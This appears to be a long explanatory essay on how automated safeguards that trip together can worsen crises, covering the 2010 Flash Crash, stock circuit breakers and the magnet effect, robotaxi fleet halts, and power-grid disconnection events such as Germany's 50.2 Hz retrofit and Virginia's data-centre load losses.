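In the official account, the fund's sale triggered the crash, and the quantities are consistent with that. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, while the price was falling, E-mini investors building up large short positions sold about 34,000 contracts more than investors building up large long positions bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in the same period. The data company Nanex objected that the program had never sent orders that would execute immediately and had only waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*,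 studied the program's trading and found that half its orders were market orders, which execute immediately.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with *spoofing* the E-mini market on 6 May 2010 and other days. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. Sarao's were large sell orders that made other traders expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty the following year, but his plea doesn't establish how much he contributed to the crash. The false orders may have made buyers more cautious, in which case spoofing was one of the reasons they withdrew, rather than an alternative explanation for the crash.

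A further explanation is that US shares trade on many venues with different rules. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, notes that shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after E-mini prices had started to rise. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in them, orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. Accenture fell to a cent at 2:47:54 pm, more than two minutes after the futures had turned. The 3M example is weaker, because that share reached its low at 2:45:47, before the New York exchange had slowed trading in any of the three. CME Group also had an interest in shifting attention from its own market to the share markets. But fragmentation is a good explanation of why some shares fell so much further than the index. Kirilenko and colleagues, summarising other research, report that the exchange-traded funds that traded at stub-quote prices also tended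 to be those with the most scattered trading.

Nanex also blamed delays in the data that exchanges sent out. The regulators' staffs did not think delays were the main cause, but they found that uncertainty about data had influenced the firms' actions. A late price looks like a wrong price to a program that compares two feeds, so delays could have triggered some of the pauses.

Most of these accounts can be true together. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The sale helps explain why the index fell, and fragmentation helps explain why certain shares fell much further than the rest. Neither could have produced a price of one cent if the usual number of market makers had still been quoting near $40.

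### Did the fastest traders change their behaviour?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any time. An account qualified if its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5 per cent of its daily trading and its position from minute to minute stayed within a much narrower band. They called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. They chose the accounts using only data from 3 to 5 May, so an account's behaviour on 6 May, the day of the crash, could not remove it from either group.

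Their main test related each group's holdings to the price, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φ Δy(t − 1) + δ y(t − 1) + β₀ Δp(t) + β₁ Δp(t − 1) + … + β₂₀ Δp(t − 20)

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, p is the price, and Δ is the change from one second to the next. The β values show whether the group buys or sells as the price moves, and with what delay. A negative δ means the group tends to bring its holdings back towards zero. The researchers estimated these numbers for normal trading and then tested whether they differed while prices were crashing.

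In normal trading, the Market Makers bought as the price fell, as a textbook market maker does, but this pattern shifted during the crash. For the High Frequency Traders, only one of the price terms changed significantly during the fall. They still tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, as they always had. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

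The published paper concludes that fast traders did not significantly alter how they managed their inventory during the crash, though it is often cited as evidence that they abandoned the market. A 2014 draft stated that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Finding no significant change doesn't prove there was none, particularly as the fall lasted only about 13 minutes. The study also can't measure withdrawal directly, because its data cover only completed trades. An account that cancelled all its quotes would look the same as one whose quotes nobody took.

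According to its inventory figures, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, 8 per cent of what the fund wanted to sell. Arbitrageurs and other traders who could hold larger positions took most of the rest. The limit on the market makers' holdings was about the same on 6 May as on the days before. A market can therefore lose its market makers' support without any program changing its rules, because a limit that hardly matters on a normal day stops them all from adding to their holdings when the selling is large enough.

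### One stock or several at once

We can't tell from a single crash whether the cause was the size of the shock or its breadth. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*. The details below are from the accepted text, as reprinted in co-author Sokolov's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

The researchers used Nasdaq trades from 2008 and 2009, in which the exchange had marked the activity of 26 high-frequency firms. They divided the trading of each of the 40 largest stocks in the sample into ten-second intervals, 45.2 million in total. After removing the part of each price change that followed the market as a whole, they kept the largest 0.1 per cent, or 45,200 extreme movements. The average price change in these intervals was 0.48 per cent, about 17 times the usual size.

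For each extreme movement, they calculated how many shares the fast firms traded, on balance, in the direction of the movement. The figure is negative when the firms traded against it, for example by buying more than they sold while a price was falling, which supports the price. The average over all extreme movements was −243 shares, so the firms gave slight support. However, the figure varied greatly with how many of the 40 stocks had an extreme movement in the same ten seconds.

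| Stocks with an extreme movement in the same ten seconds | Number of movements | Fast firms' net trading with the movement, shares per stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | −1,295 |
| 2 | 7,326 | −55 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 3 | 4,353 | +389 |
| 5 | 2,210 | +288 |
| 10 | 690 | +796 |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | +1,684 |

When one stock moved alone, the fast firms absorbed about 1,300 shares. When two moved together, this support disappeared, and when three or more did, the firms added to the pressure. The size of the movements doesn't explain the change, because simultaneous movements were slightly smaller on average, and across the whole sample the firms gave more support in the largest movements than in the smallest. In this period, 57 per cent of all movements coincided with a movement in at least one other stock.

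The researchers' explanation is that the firms were reaching their risk limits. They estimated how much the fast firms as a group could lose in the next ten seconds on the shares they had just acquired. The figure was $287 in intervals with no extreme movement, $936 when one stock moved and over $5,000 when more than ten did. As more stocks became involved, the firms reduced both kinds of trading, but they cut the supporting kind faster. This fits the inventory caps described earlier, since a firm that could hold one falling stock may not want to hold eleven. The researchers could not see any firm's capital or actual limits, so their explanation is a plausible inference.

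The sample has other weaknesses. Two-thirds of the movements date from September to November 2008, the worst months of the financial crisis. Nasdaq handled only 30 to 40 per cent of the trading in these stocks, so a firm buying there might have been selling elsewhere. Fast firms did stop providing support during the simultaneous movements, but even then they traded in the direction of the price change less than they usually do for a change of that size.

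Other results depend on how long and how large a price movement must be to count. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined crashes lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq stocks and found that fast traders made them significantly worse, while slower traders helped prices recover. Both studies could be right, because a firm that sells in the first second and buys in the next nine appears as a buyer over the full ten seconds. In another of his essays, Sokolov found that market makers in Canada and the United States generally stayed during sharp movements within the day. But he counted the largest tenth of movements, a far milder test than the largest thousandth.

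Automated market makers usually cope with a shock to one stock, and the evidence gives little support to the idea that they withdraw whenever prices jump. The clearest failure occurs when several stocks are hit within the same few seconds. Testing any number of stocks one at a time would not have revealed this failure.

### Was it reasonable to withdraw?

An individual firm had a strong reason to stop trading on 6 May. Suppose a market maker had bought a $40 share for $15 during the crash and resold it for $30 a minute later. The exchange would have cancelled the purchase, which was more than 60 per cent below the earlier price, but let the sale stand, because it was only 25 per cent below. The firm would then have owed a share it no longer had, and replacing it at $40 would have turned an apparent $15 profit into a $10 loss. During the crash, nobody knew what threshold the exchanges would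 use for cancelling trades.

Huang and Wang (2008), in *Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare*, give a more general reason. In their model, a trader who pays to be present in a market all the time isn't fully compensated for the benefit to others. Each trader therefore supplies less liquidity than would be best for everyone, and market forces do not correct the shortfall. The E-mini market also did not require firms to keep quoting, so the firms that left broke no rule and, on this theory, behaved as one would expect.

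A market maker that stays in a falling market may profit. Brogaard and colleagues estimated that fast firms earned about $3,800 per stock on an average day, and some $220 more for each extreme movement. These estimates are noisy, however, and the researchers could not establish separately whether simultaneous movements were profitable. Anyone who bought at half price on 6 May, and whose trade was not cancelled, made a large profit within half an hour. But a firm has to survive the cases in which the price does not recover. Buying in a falling market is much safer if other buyers are about to return, so what was reasonable for each firm depended on what it expected the others to do.

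### Later cases

Sokolov notes that an official report on the sudden swing in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014 also describes a drop in liquidity. Timothy Massad, then chairman of the CFTC, observed that in such moves traders tend to cancel their best quotes and place new ones further from the current price. After this partial withdrawal, the order book still contains plenty of orders, but a seller has to accept a much lower price to reach them.

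The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 was larger relative to its market. Prices fell after President Trump threatened a new 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and within about a day exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money, according to widely published counts. This process, called *liquidation*, is another automatic fallback. When a trader's collateral no longer covers the likely loss, the exchange closes the position to protect the lender. If the trader had bet on rising prices, closing the position means selling into a falling market, which pushes the price towards the level at which the next trader's position closes. USDe, a token designed to stay at a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance while it traded close to a dollar elsewhere, much as Accenture had fallen to a cent after the index had begun to recover.

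Some exchanges also ran short of buyers for the positions they were closing, so they used *auto-deleveraging*, which forcibly closes profitable positions on the other side. A market maker often holds such a position as a hedge against coins it has bought. If the exchange closes the hedge, the firm is left with coins that are losing value and has good reason to stop quoting. As with the cancelled trades in 2010, a rule meant to limit the damage could penalise the firms that stayed.

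The liquidations are well documented, but the market makers' withdrawal is less so. Order books became very thin, which could have happened because firms cancelled their quotes or because forced sales used up quotes faster than firms could replace them. Telling these causes apart requires a record of each order and cancellation, linked to the account that made it, which most large crypto exchanges don't publish. Joint withdrawal probably made the crash worse, but by how much is unknown.

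## Is one pause for everyone safer than many separate pauses?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading firms in US markets paused their own programs one by one, and buyers' orders ran out. The futures exchange then stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover.

The five-second halt came from an automatic safeguard called *stop logic*, which prevents a burst of stop-loss orders from driving the price far outside its normal range. IFM explains that during the halt traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. The mutual fund group whose sale had helped start the fall still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and according to FOW its program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51 pm.

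According to slides from a joint meeting of the SEC and CFTC (2010) later that month, the rebound began at the halt. CME Group (2010) credits the halt with the recovery, but the halt was the company's own safeguard. The timing suggests that the halt helped, but prices had already fallen so far that bargain hunters might have returned without it. The halt also didn't cover shares, many of which kept falling.

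### What changes when everyone stops

When one firm pauses, trading continues without it, and the next sell order may execute at a worse price. If the exchange halts trading for everyone, that order waits. No new price appears to trigger more stop-loss orders, and the firms that withdrew have time to check their data.

Suppose sellers send orders for 1,000 shares every second, and the remaining buyers want only 2,000 shares at prices near normal. The firms that have withdrawn need five seconds for their checks and will then offer to buy another 8,000. If trading continues, the buy orders run out after two seconds, and the next 3,000 shares sell at whatever prices are left. If trading halts for five seconds, sell orders for 5,000 shares build up, but they then meet buy orders for 10,000.

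A known restart time also helps the firms return. A firm that comes back alone may have to buy from every seller, so each firm has reason to let others go first. If trading restarts for everyone at a stated time, no firm has to return first. US share exchanges usually reopen with an auction, which collects orders and executes as many as it can at a single price. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare downward price spirals to bank runs and say that halts are the standard tool against them but are still poorly understood.

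### The US rules

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading after a price move of a set size. The United States has circuit breakers for the whole share market and others for single securities. The market-wide thresholds below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by exchanges and advisers from investment and trading firms.

| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close | Effect on trading |
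|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| 20 per cent | No more trading that day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day.

For single securities, a system called *limit up–limit down* sets a price band around the average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5 per cent in each direction. Exchanges may not execute trades outside it. If trading can't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes.

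Regulators reached these numbers largely by trial and error. The first market-wide thresholds, adopted in 1988 after the previous year's crash, were equivalent to falls of about 12 and 19 per cent in the Dow Jones index. By 1998 the lowest threshold was 10 per cent, and first-level halts did not apply after 2:30 pm. The crash of 6 May 2010 did not trigger a halt because the Dow fell only about 9 per cent, and did so after 2:30. Regulators then introduced the current market-wide thresholds, the single-security limits and a ban on stub quotes.

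### August 2015: more than a thousand separate halts

The single-security limits had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US share prices plunged at the opening. Exchanges halted individual securities 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds. Four-fifths of such products had no halts.

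An exchange-traded fund normally trades close to the value of its holdings because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need current prices for the holdings and the ability to trade them. Suppose a fund holds ten stocks in equal amounts and three have stopped trading. If each might reopen anywhere between its last price and 20 per cent lower, the fund's value is uncertain by 6 per cent. A market maker that usually earns a cent or two a share has good reason to quote a much worse price or none. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), writing for the fund provider BlackRock, blamed impaired arbitrage of this kind for the gap between funds' prices and the value of their holdings.

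The halts also began and ended at different times. One fund, PowerShares S&P 500 Low Volatility, had three halts between 9:30 and 9:48 am, with 15 seconds of trading between each halt and the next. Novick and colleagues report that 773 of the day's halts followed a rise in price and 505 followed a fall. The limits therefore often slowed prices' return to normal.

The halts were only one cause. The main account, the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), also examines how the exchanges opened that morning. Its summary, reprinted as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, shows that by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. Orders close to the best price were more than 70 per cent below normal for the largest companies and more than 90 per cent below for funds. A fund that tracked the Nasdaq 100 was extremely volatile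 even though all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time. Buyers had evidently become scarce for other reasons too, and we cannot know how the morning would have gone without the halts.

A market-wide halt would have stopped all trading at once, but it never took effect. The largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8 per cent, and its holdings fell 8 per cent at current prices. The official index fell only 5.2 per cent because it used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York exchange. The separate delays in opening shares thus kept the index's fall below the 7 per cent needed to trigger a common halt. S&P Dow Jones Indices later changed its calculation to include trades on other exchanges.

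### March 2020: four market-wide halts

When the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States, the common halt took effect four times in ten days, each time at the 7 per cent threshold.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0 per cent | −7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6 per cent | −9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2 per cent | −12 per cent |
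| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8 per cent | −5.2 per cent |

Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Their notices on 18 March gave the reopening time to the second, 1:11:17 pm. Every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended. Futures stopped about a minute later than shares because CME Group's staff had to halt them manually after hearing the news on a conference call. Some 4,400 contracts traded in that minute.

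The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes moved less after reopening, and the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as ordinary opening auctions had in January. This is good evidence that buyers came back, but weaker evidence that the halts calmed the market, because three of them began within six minutes of the opening, and the first 15 minutes are usually the most volatile of the day. The group's members and advisers also had an interest in the existing system, which they wanted to make permanent.

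*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger method, comparing the change after a halt with that in a comparison group. It found that halts made prices more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after reopening. But halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concluded that they helped to stabilise the market overall.

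Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the March 2020 halts were necessary. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. Investors were reacting to bad news, and the market might have coped without a halt. If he is right, the halts tested whether a common pause does harm more than whether it can rescue a market that has lost its buyers.

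### China's four-day circuit breaker

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, note that it reached the second threshold within seven minutes after the first halt. On 7 January the market reached both again, and the session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, judged the two halts a failure.

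China's rule stopped everyone and had a known restart time, so neither feature is enough to make a halt helpful. Its thresholds were low for a volatile market and very close together. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do so at once.

Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5 per cent in the Dow halted trading for half an hour. Prices dropped again when trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the total fall reached about 7 per cent, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little sign that the first halt had been necessary and recommended much higher thresholds.

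### How an expected halt can bring itself about

When traders expect a halt, they sell early, and their selling makes the halt more likely. They call this the *magnet effect*. Chen and his co-authors built a model to find out whether the effect can arise without panic or error.

In the model, two investors trade shares and can borrow from each other. They disagree about how fast dividends will grow, so the optimist usually borrows to own more shares. Let P₁ be the price if everyone shared the optimist's view and P₂ the price if everyone shared the pessimist's. Without a circuit breaker, the market price P satisfies

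1/P = w₁/P₁ + w₂/P₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the two investors' shares of total wealth. In an invented example, the optimist's price is 104 and the pessimist's is 96. If the pessimist has a tenth of the wealth, the market price is about 103.

If a rule closes the market when the price falls to a set fraction of its starting level, the optimist can't sell after closure, and an optimist in debt might be unable to repay the loan if prices fell further. The optimist therefore has to give up all borrowing before the market closes and can no longer support the higher price. The closing price is the pessimist's 96, however little of the wealth the pessimist has. In the example, this is about 7 per cent below the price without the rule. If the pessimist had half the wealth, the price without the rule would be 99.8, and the gap would be only 4 per cent. The effect is larger when the pessimist has less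 of the wealth, which surprised the researchers.

The optimist foresees this and starts to sell before the market reaches the threshold. This makes the price more volatile and pushes it closer to the threshold. When the price is far from the threshold, the rule hardly changes the chance of reaching it. Its effect grows as the price approaches, then shrinks to nothing just before the threshold, when the market would reach that price with or without the rule.

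Chen and colleagues therefore warn that price records from before a circuit breaker existed will understate how often the market will hit the threshold, so designers who rely on them may set it too tight.

The model measures the harm of a halt better than its benefit. It starts with a market that works perfectly, so a halt has no missing buyers to bring back. A halt also closes the market until the end of the model's trading period, which is more like China's second threshold than a 15-minute halt. The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), finds that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

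### Tests of the magnet effect

Full halts are too rare for a good statistical test, so the researchers used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, all of which matches the model. However, the market nears a threshold only on bad days, when investors would trade nervously under any rule, so the pattern can't prove that the threshold caused these changes.

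Other evidence on March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to sell. The Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, because the index kept falling after each halt and on 16 March turned back shortly before the 13 per cent threshold. This argument is weak, because a market can be drawn towards a threshold and then keep falling for good reasons. On 16 March the index crossed 7 per cent one second after the opening, leaving no time to observe a rush.

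The case for a magnet effect is therefore strongest in theory and in China, where the thresholds were tight and the penalty for selling late was severe. It is weaker for a 7 per cent threshold that the S&P 500 had reached on only 16 days since 1962. Chen recommends wider thresholds in more volatile markets, and triggers that respond to disorderly trading as well as to a fall in price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a halt triggered by volatility reduces the magnet effect. Such triggers would be harder for traders to follow. Winkelmann (2025) describes a related trade-off between keeping rules simple and transparent and letting prices update without delay.

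### What carries over to other fleets

A trading halt works by stopping both buyers and sellers. A robotaxi operator can stop only its own cars, and other traffic keeps arriving behind them. A trading halt makes some investors wait for cash they need, but it doesn't physically block anyone, while a stopped car may fill the only lane and hold up an ambulance. Stopping a whole fleet at once therefore helps only if the cars end up out of the way. During the 2025 blackout, Waymo suspended service and parked its cars or called them back, which is closer to a useful common halt than ordering them to stop on the spot.

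An exchange can halt all trading because every order passes through it. Cars that have lost contact with their operator can't receive a command to pull over, so a common pause needs either a separate channel that still works after the fault or a rule already stored in each car.

The operator must also have a measure that shows the problem while the fleet is in trouble, which the index failed to do in August 2015. In the earlier example of 800 cars and 20 helpers, once most of the cars are waiting, new requests settle at only about 50% above the normal level. An alarm based on new requests could therefore miss a jam that a count of waiting cars would reveal.

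Restarting is harder on a street than in a market. An auction lets thousands of traders return at the same instant, but cars queued at a junction have to leave in order from the front, so shared timing is useless to them without a plan for who moves first. Markets also rehearse halts. The systems that distribute US share prices run tests four times a year, and the Working Group wanted all designated firms to prove annually that they could handle stop and resume messages.

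The magnet effect probably matters less for cars. A trader sells early to avoid being locked in, but a robotaxi gains nothing by hurrying into a junction before a suspension. False alarms are a bigger problem for cars than for markets. The Working Group called the S&P 500 calculation a single point of failure because it had no fully independent backup. A wrong index value might halt share trading for 15 minutes, but a false order to stop could leave hundreds of cars stationary in the road at once.

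## How did power grids deal with equipment set to disconnect at the same moment?

A power grid cannot pause for a few minutes as a stock exchange can, because its wires store almost no energy and generators have to produce what customers use from one second to the next. When they produce too little, the large rotating machines in power stations slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value of 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe or 60 Hz in North America. When they produce too much, the machines speed up and the frequency rises. To correct sudden imbalances, operators keep a *reserve* of capacity that can raise or lower its output within seconds. Continental Europe's reserve covers an imbalance of up to 3 gigawatts (GW), about the output of three large power stations.

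Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so any device can measure it where it is plugged in. Devices with the same threshold will therefore disconnect together, even if they have different owners and no link to one another. If several hundred thousand rooftop solar systems disconnect at once, they can remove more power than the grid's reserve can replace.

### The 50.2 Hz problem

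Until 2011, German rules required generators on the low-voltage network to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This is sensible for a single generator, since a high frequency means that the grid has too much power. Disconnecting also protects repair workers, who could be electrocuted if a solar installation kept a stretch of wire live after a fault had cut that stretch off from the rest of the grid.

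The rule dated from a time when small systems hardly mattered. Even in the first half of 2011, solar power supplied only a little over 3.5 per cent of Germany's electricity, according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), an investigation by the country's grid engineers. But that average understates solar's share at noon on a sunny day. *Grid-related ancillary services*, published by the German economics ministry (BMWi), says that around 9 GW of solar capacity could have shut down abruptly, three times Europe's reserve.

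Suppose a fault leaves the grid with 3 GW too much power at midday and the frequency climbs to 50.2 Hz. Disconnecting 3 GW of solar power would restore the balance, but all 9 GW set to disconnect at that frequency switch off together. The surplus becomes a 6 GW shortage, twice what the reserve can supply.

The frequency had already gone well above 50.2 Hz once, in the north-eastern part of the European grid, which had surplus power after the grid split into three parts on 4 November 2006. The split happened after ten in the evening, when solar panels produce nothing.

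Testing individual inverters could not have revealed the problem, because an inverter passed its test by disconnecting at the required frequency. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, an account by the testing and certification company DNV, presents the case as a reason to test the whole system as well as its components.

### Resetting the inverters

Since April 2011, a better rule had required new solar systems to reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, by 40 per cent of its level for each further hertz, and to disconnect only at 51.5 Hz. For the older systems, FNN considered the same gradual reduction or, more crudely, giving different types of inverter different shut-off frequencies. The table compares the settings for 9 GW of solar power. The last column assumes, for simplicity, that the shut-off frequencies are spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz.

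| Frequency | Power lost under the old rule | Power lost with gradual reduction | Power lost with spread thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3 Hz | 9 GW | 0.4 GW | 0.7 GW |
| 50.5 Hz | 9 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.1 GW |
| 51.0 Hz | 9 GW | 2.9 GW | 5.5 GW |

With either new setting, the loss grows with the size of the disturbance and stops growing once the frequency stops rising. Under the old rule, the full 9 GW was lost before anyone could tell whether a smaller cut would be enough.

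FNN also had to decide how the systems would reconnect, since 9 GW returning at once would disturb the grid again. Systems with gradual reduction would reconnect when the frequency had fallen to 50.05 Hz, in some cases after another minute. Each of the others would reconnect at the frequency where it had shut off, after 30 seconds, so those systems would return in stages too.

About 315,000 systems needed new settings, all of them larger than 10 kilowatts and in operation only since after 1 September 2005. FNN expected roughly a third of them, totaling 4 GW, to get the gradual reduction and the rest to get spread thresholds. Most of the work required a visit because technicians could usually reset only systems well above 100 kilowatts remotely. FNN therefore planned on about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, and estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or about €200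 to €560 per system. This excludes the management costs of grid operators and inverter makers, which FNN left open.

The legal basis for the retrofit, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), took effect on 26 July 2012. It made the grid operators responsible for the work and required owners to cooperate. The purpose was to make inverters switch off at different frequencies, according to a local operator's instruction sheet, Stadtwerke Flensburg's *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012). According to BMWi, the grid operators also paid for the retrofit, which is reasonable because the owners had installed equipment that complied with the rules and would have gained nothing from changing it.

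The exemption for systems of 10 kilowatts or less spared most family homes. It was tolerable because some inverters could still disconnect at the same moment, as long as the total power lost stayed within the grid's reserve. NS Energy describes these limits as minimum requirements chosen to keep the programme cost-effective.

Some 90,000 systems of between 30 and 100 kilowatts should have had new settings by May 2014, but the need to coordinate grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers delayed the work, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). In *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014), ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, expected Germany and Italy to finish their programmes by the end of 2015, or possibly a year later.

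By then a second study for the ministry had found a similar fault at low frequency. Wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. This threshold is worse in principle than the first, because at low frequency even the first generator to disconnect deepens the shortage. The loss of solar power at 50.2 Hz could also have pulled the frequency down to 49.5 Hz and triggered the second shutdown. In December 2014 the German cabinet adopted an amendment that required the operators of about 21,000 plants to change their settings.

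### California, August 2016: a false reading

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire spread towards four high-voltage lines in southern California and caused a series of short circuits, which engineers call faults. Protective equipment correctly cleared them within a fraction of a second. Nearly 1,200 megawatts (MW) of solar generation still stopped, according to National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages*.

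The official investigation is NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, a summary by the engineering association ESIG, gives two main reasons for the loss. Some inverters responded to false frequency readings, and others stopped feeding in power because the voltage was more than 10 per cent above or below normal.

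The false readings caused most of the loss, about 700 MW. A fault distorts the alternating current's waveform for a few thousandths of a second, and an inverter that calculates the frequency from so short a sample can get it badly wrong. The inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz and shut down instantly, though the grid's true frequency stayed close to 60 Hz. A single inverter does little harm by reacting to a bad reading, so nobody had much reason to make it wait for a second one, but inverters that calculate frequency the same way make the same mistake at the same moment.

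A NERC standard set a range of voltages and frequencies within which a plant's protection was not allowed to disconnect it. Many owners and manufacturers had also misunderstood this rule, treating the edge of the range as the point where their equipment was supposed to disconnect, even if it could have safely stayed connected.

### Britain, August 2019: trains that could not restart

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. National Grid ESO, which then operated the British system, reported that the offshore wind farm Hornsea One lost 737 MW and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant lost another 244 MW. About 500 MW of small generators also disconnected, because the disturbance triggered protection meant for generators that have been cut off from the grid. The gas plant's other turbines then shut down, which brought the total loss to almost 1,900 MW.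 The system had about 1,000 MW in reserve.

When the frequency reached 48.8 Hz, automatic relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. These disconnections are the grid's own fallback and happen in stages, each at a lower frequency than the last. The first stage was enough, and the frequency recovered within minutes. All the customers had power again in about 45 minutes.

The railway took much longer to recover. About 60 electric trains on routes through London had shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart about half, but the rest needed a technician, and some passengers were stuck for hours. The shutdown slightly eased the power shortage that had triggered it, because the trains stopped drawing power, but each stopped train blocked the ones behind it, and the number of technicians limited how fast the line could clear. The shutdown lasted far longer than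 the low frequency, which suggests that the trains' designers paid more attention to when the protection should act than to how 60 trains would restart.

### Virginia, July 2024: three dips in a minute

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of their demand left the grid in little more than a minute. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the sequence of events from the start.

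At about 7 pm, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to earth, failed on a transmission line and caused a permanent fault. The line's protection switched it off and then automatically back on, which usually works because most faults are brief. This time, each attempt recreated the short circuit. There were three attempts at each end of the line, two of them simultaneous. Together with the original fault, they caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds.

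Data centres bridge such dips with an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), usually a bank of batteries that takes over at once and returns the load to the grid when the voltage recovers. Many sites also count the dips. Typically, if three occur within a minute, the site switches to its backup supply and stays there until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand. The rule is prudent for one data centre, because three dips in a minute may mean that the grid supply is about to fail, and the batteries will not last long.

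At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW disconnected, more than four-fifths of the total loss, and did not return for hours. Equipment at each site had counted the repeated attempts to restore the line as separate disturbances, so one broken arrester triggered a rule that its designers probably meant for a failing grid. NERC recommends considering this kind of load when setting the timing of those attempts.

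Losing demand has the opposite effect to losing generation, so the frequency and the voltage rose. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, which was harmless, but the voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports it. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened the grid, but it warned that operators had traditionally planned for the sudden loss of large generators and not for a loss of demand on this scale.

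### Virginia again, July 2026

It happened again on a larger scale two years later. The regional grid operator, PJM, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, the largest in its history. In July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service just before 8 am, and 2,970 MW of data centres moved to their own generators. The voltage rose because they had left, and this triggered a second wave of 1,099 MW. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the net fall in demand, perhaps because some load had returned in the meantime.)

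The first wave had a common cause, and the second was a cascade. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes.

These events are easy to overlook from inside a data centre. The trade magazine POWER points out that none of the grid's trouble appears as a problem in a data centre's own event log. The computers kept running, so the owner would consider the fallback a success.

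### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

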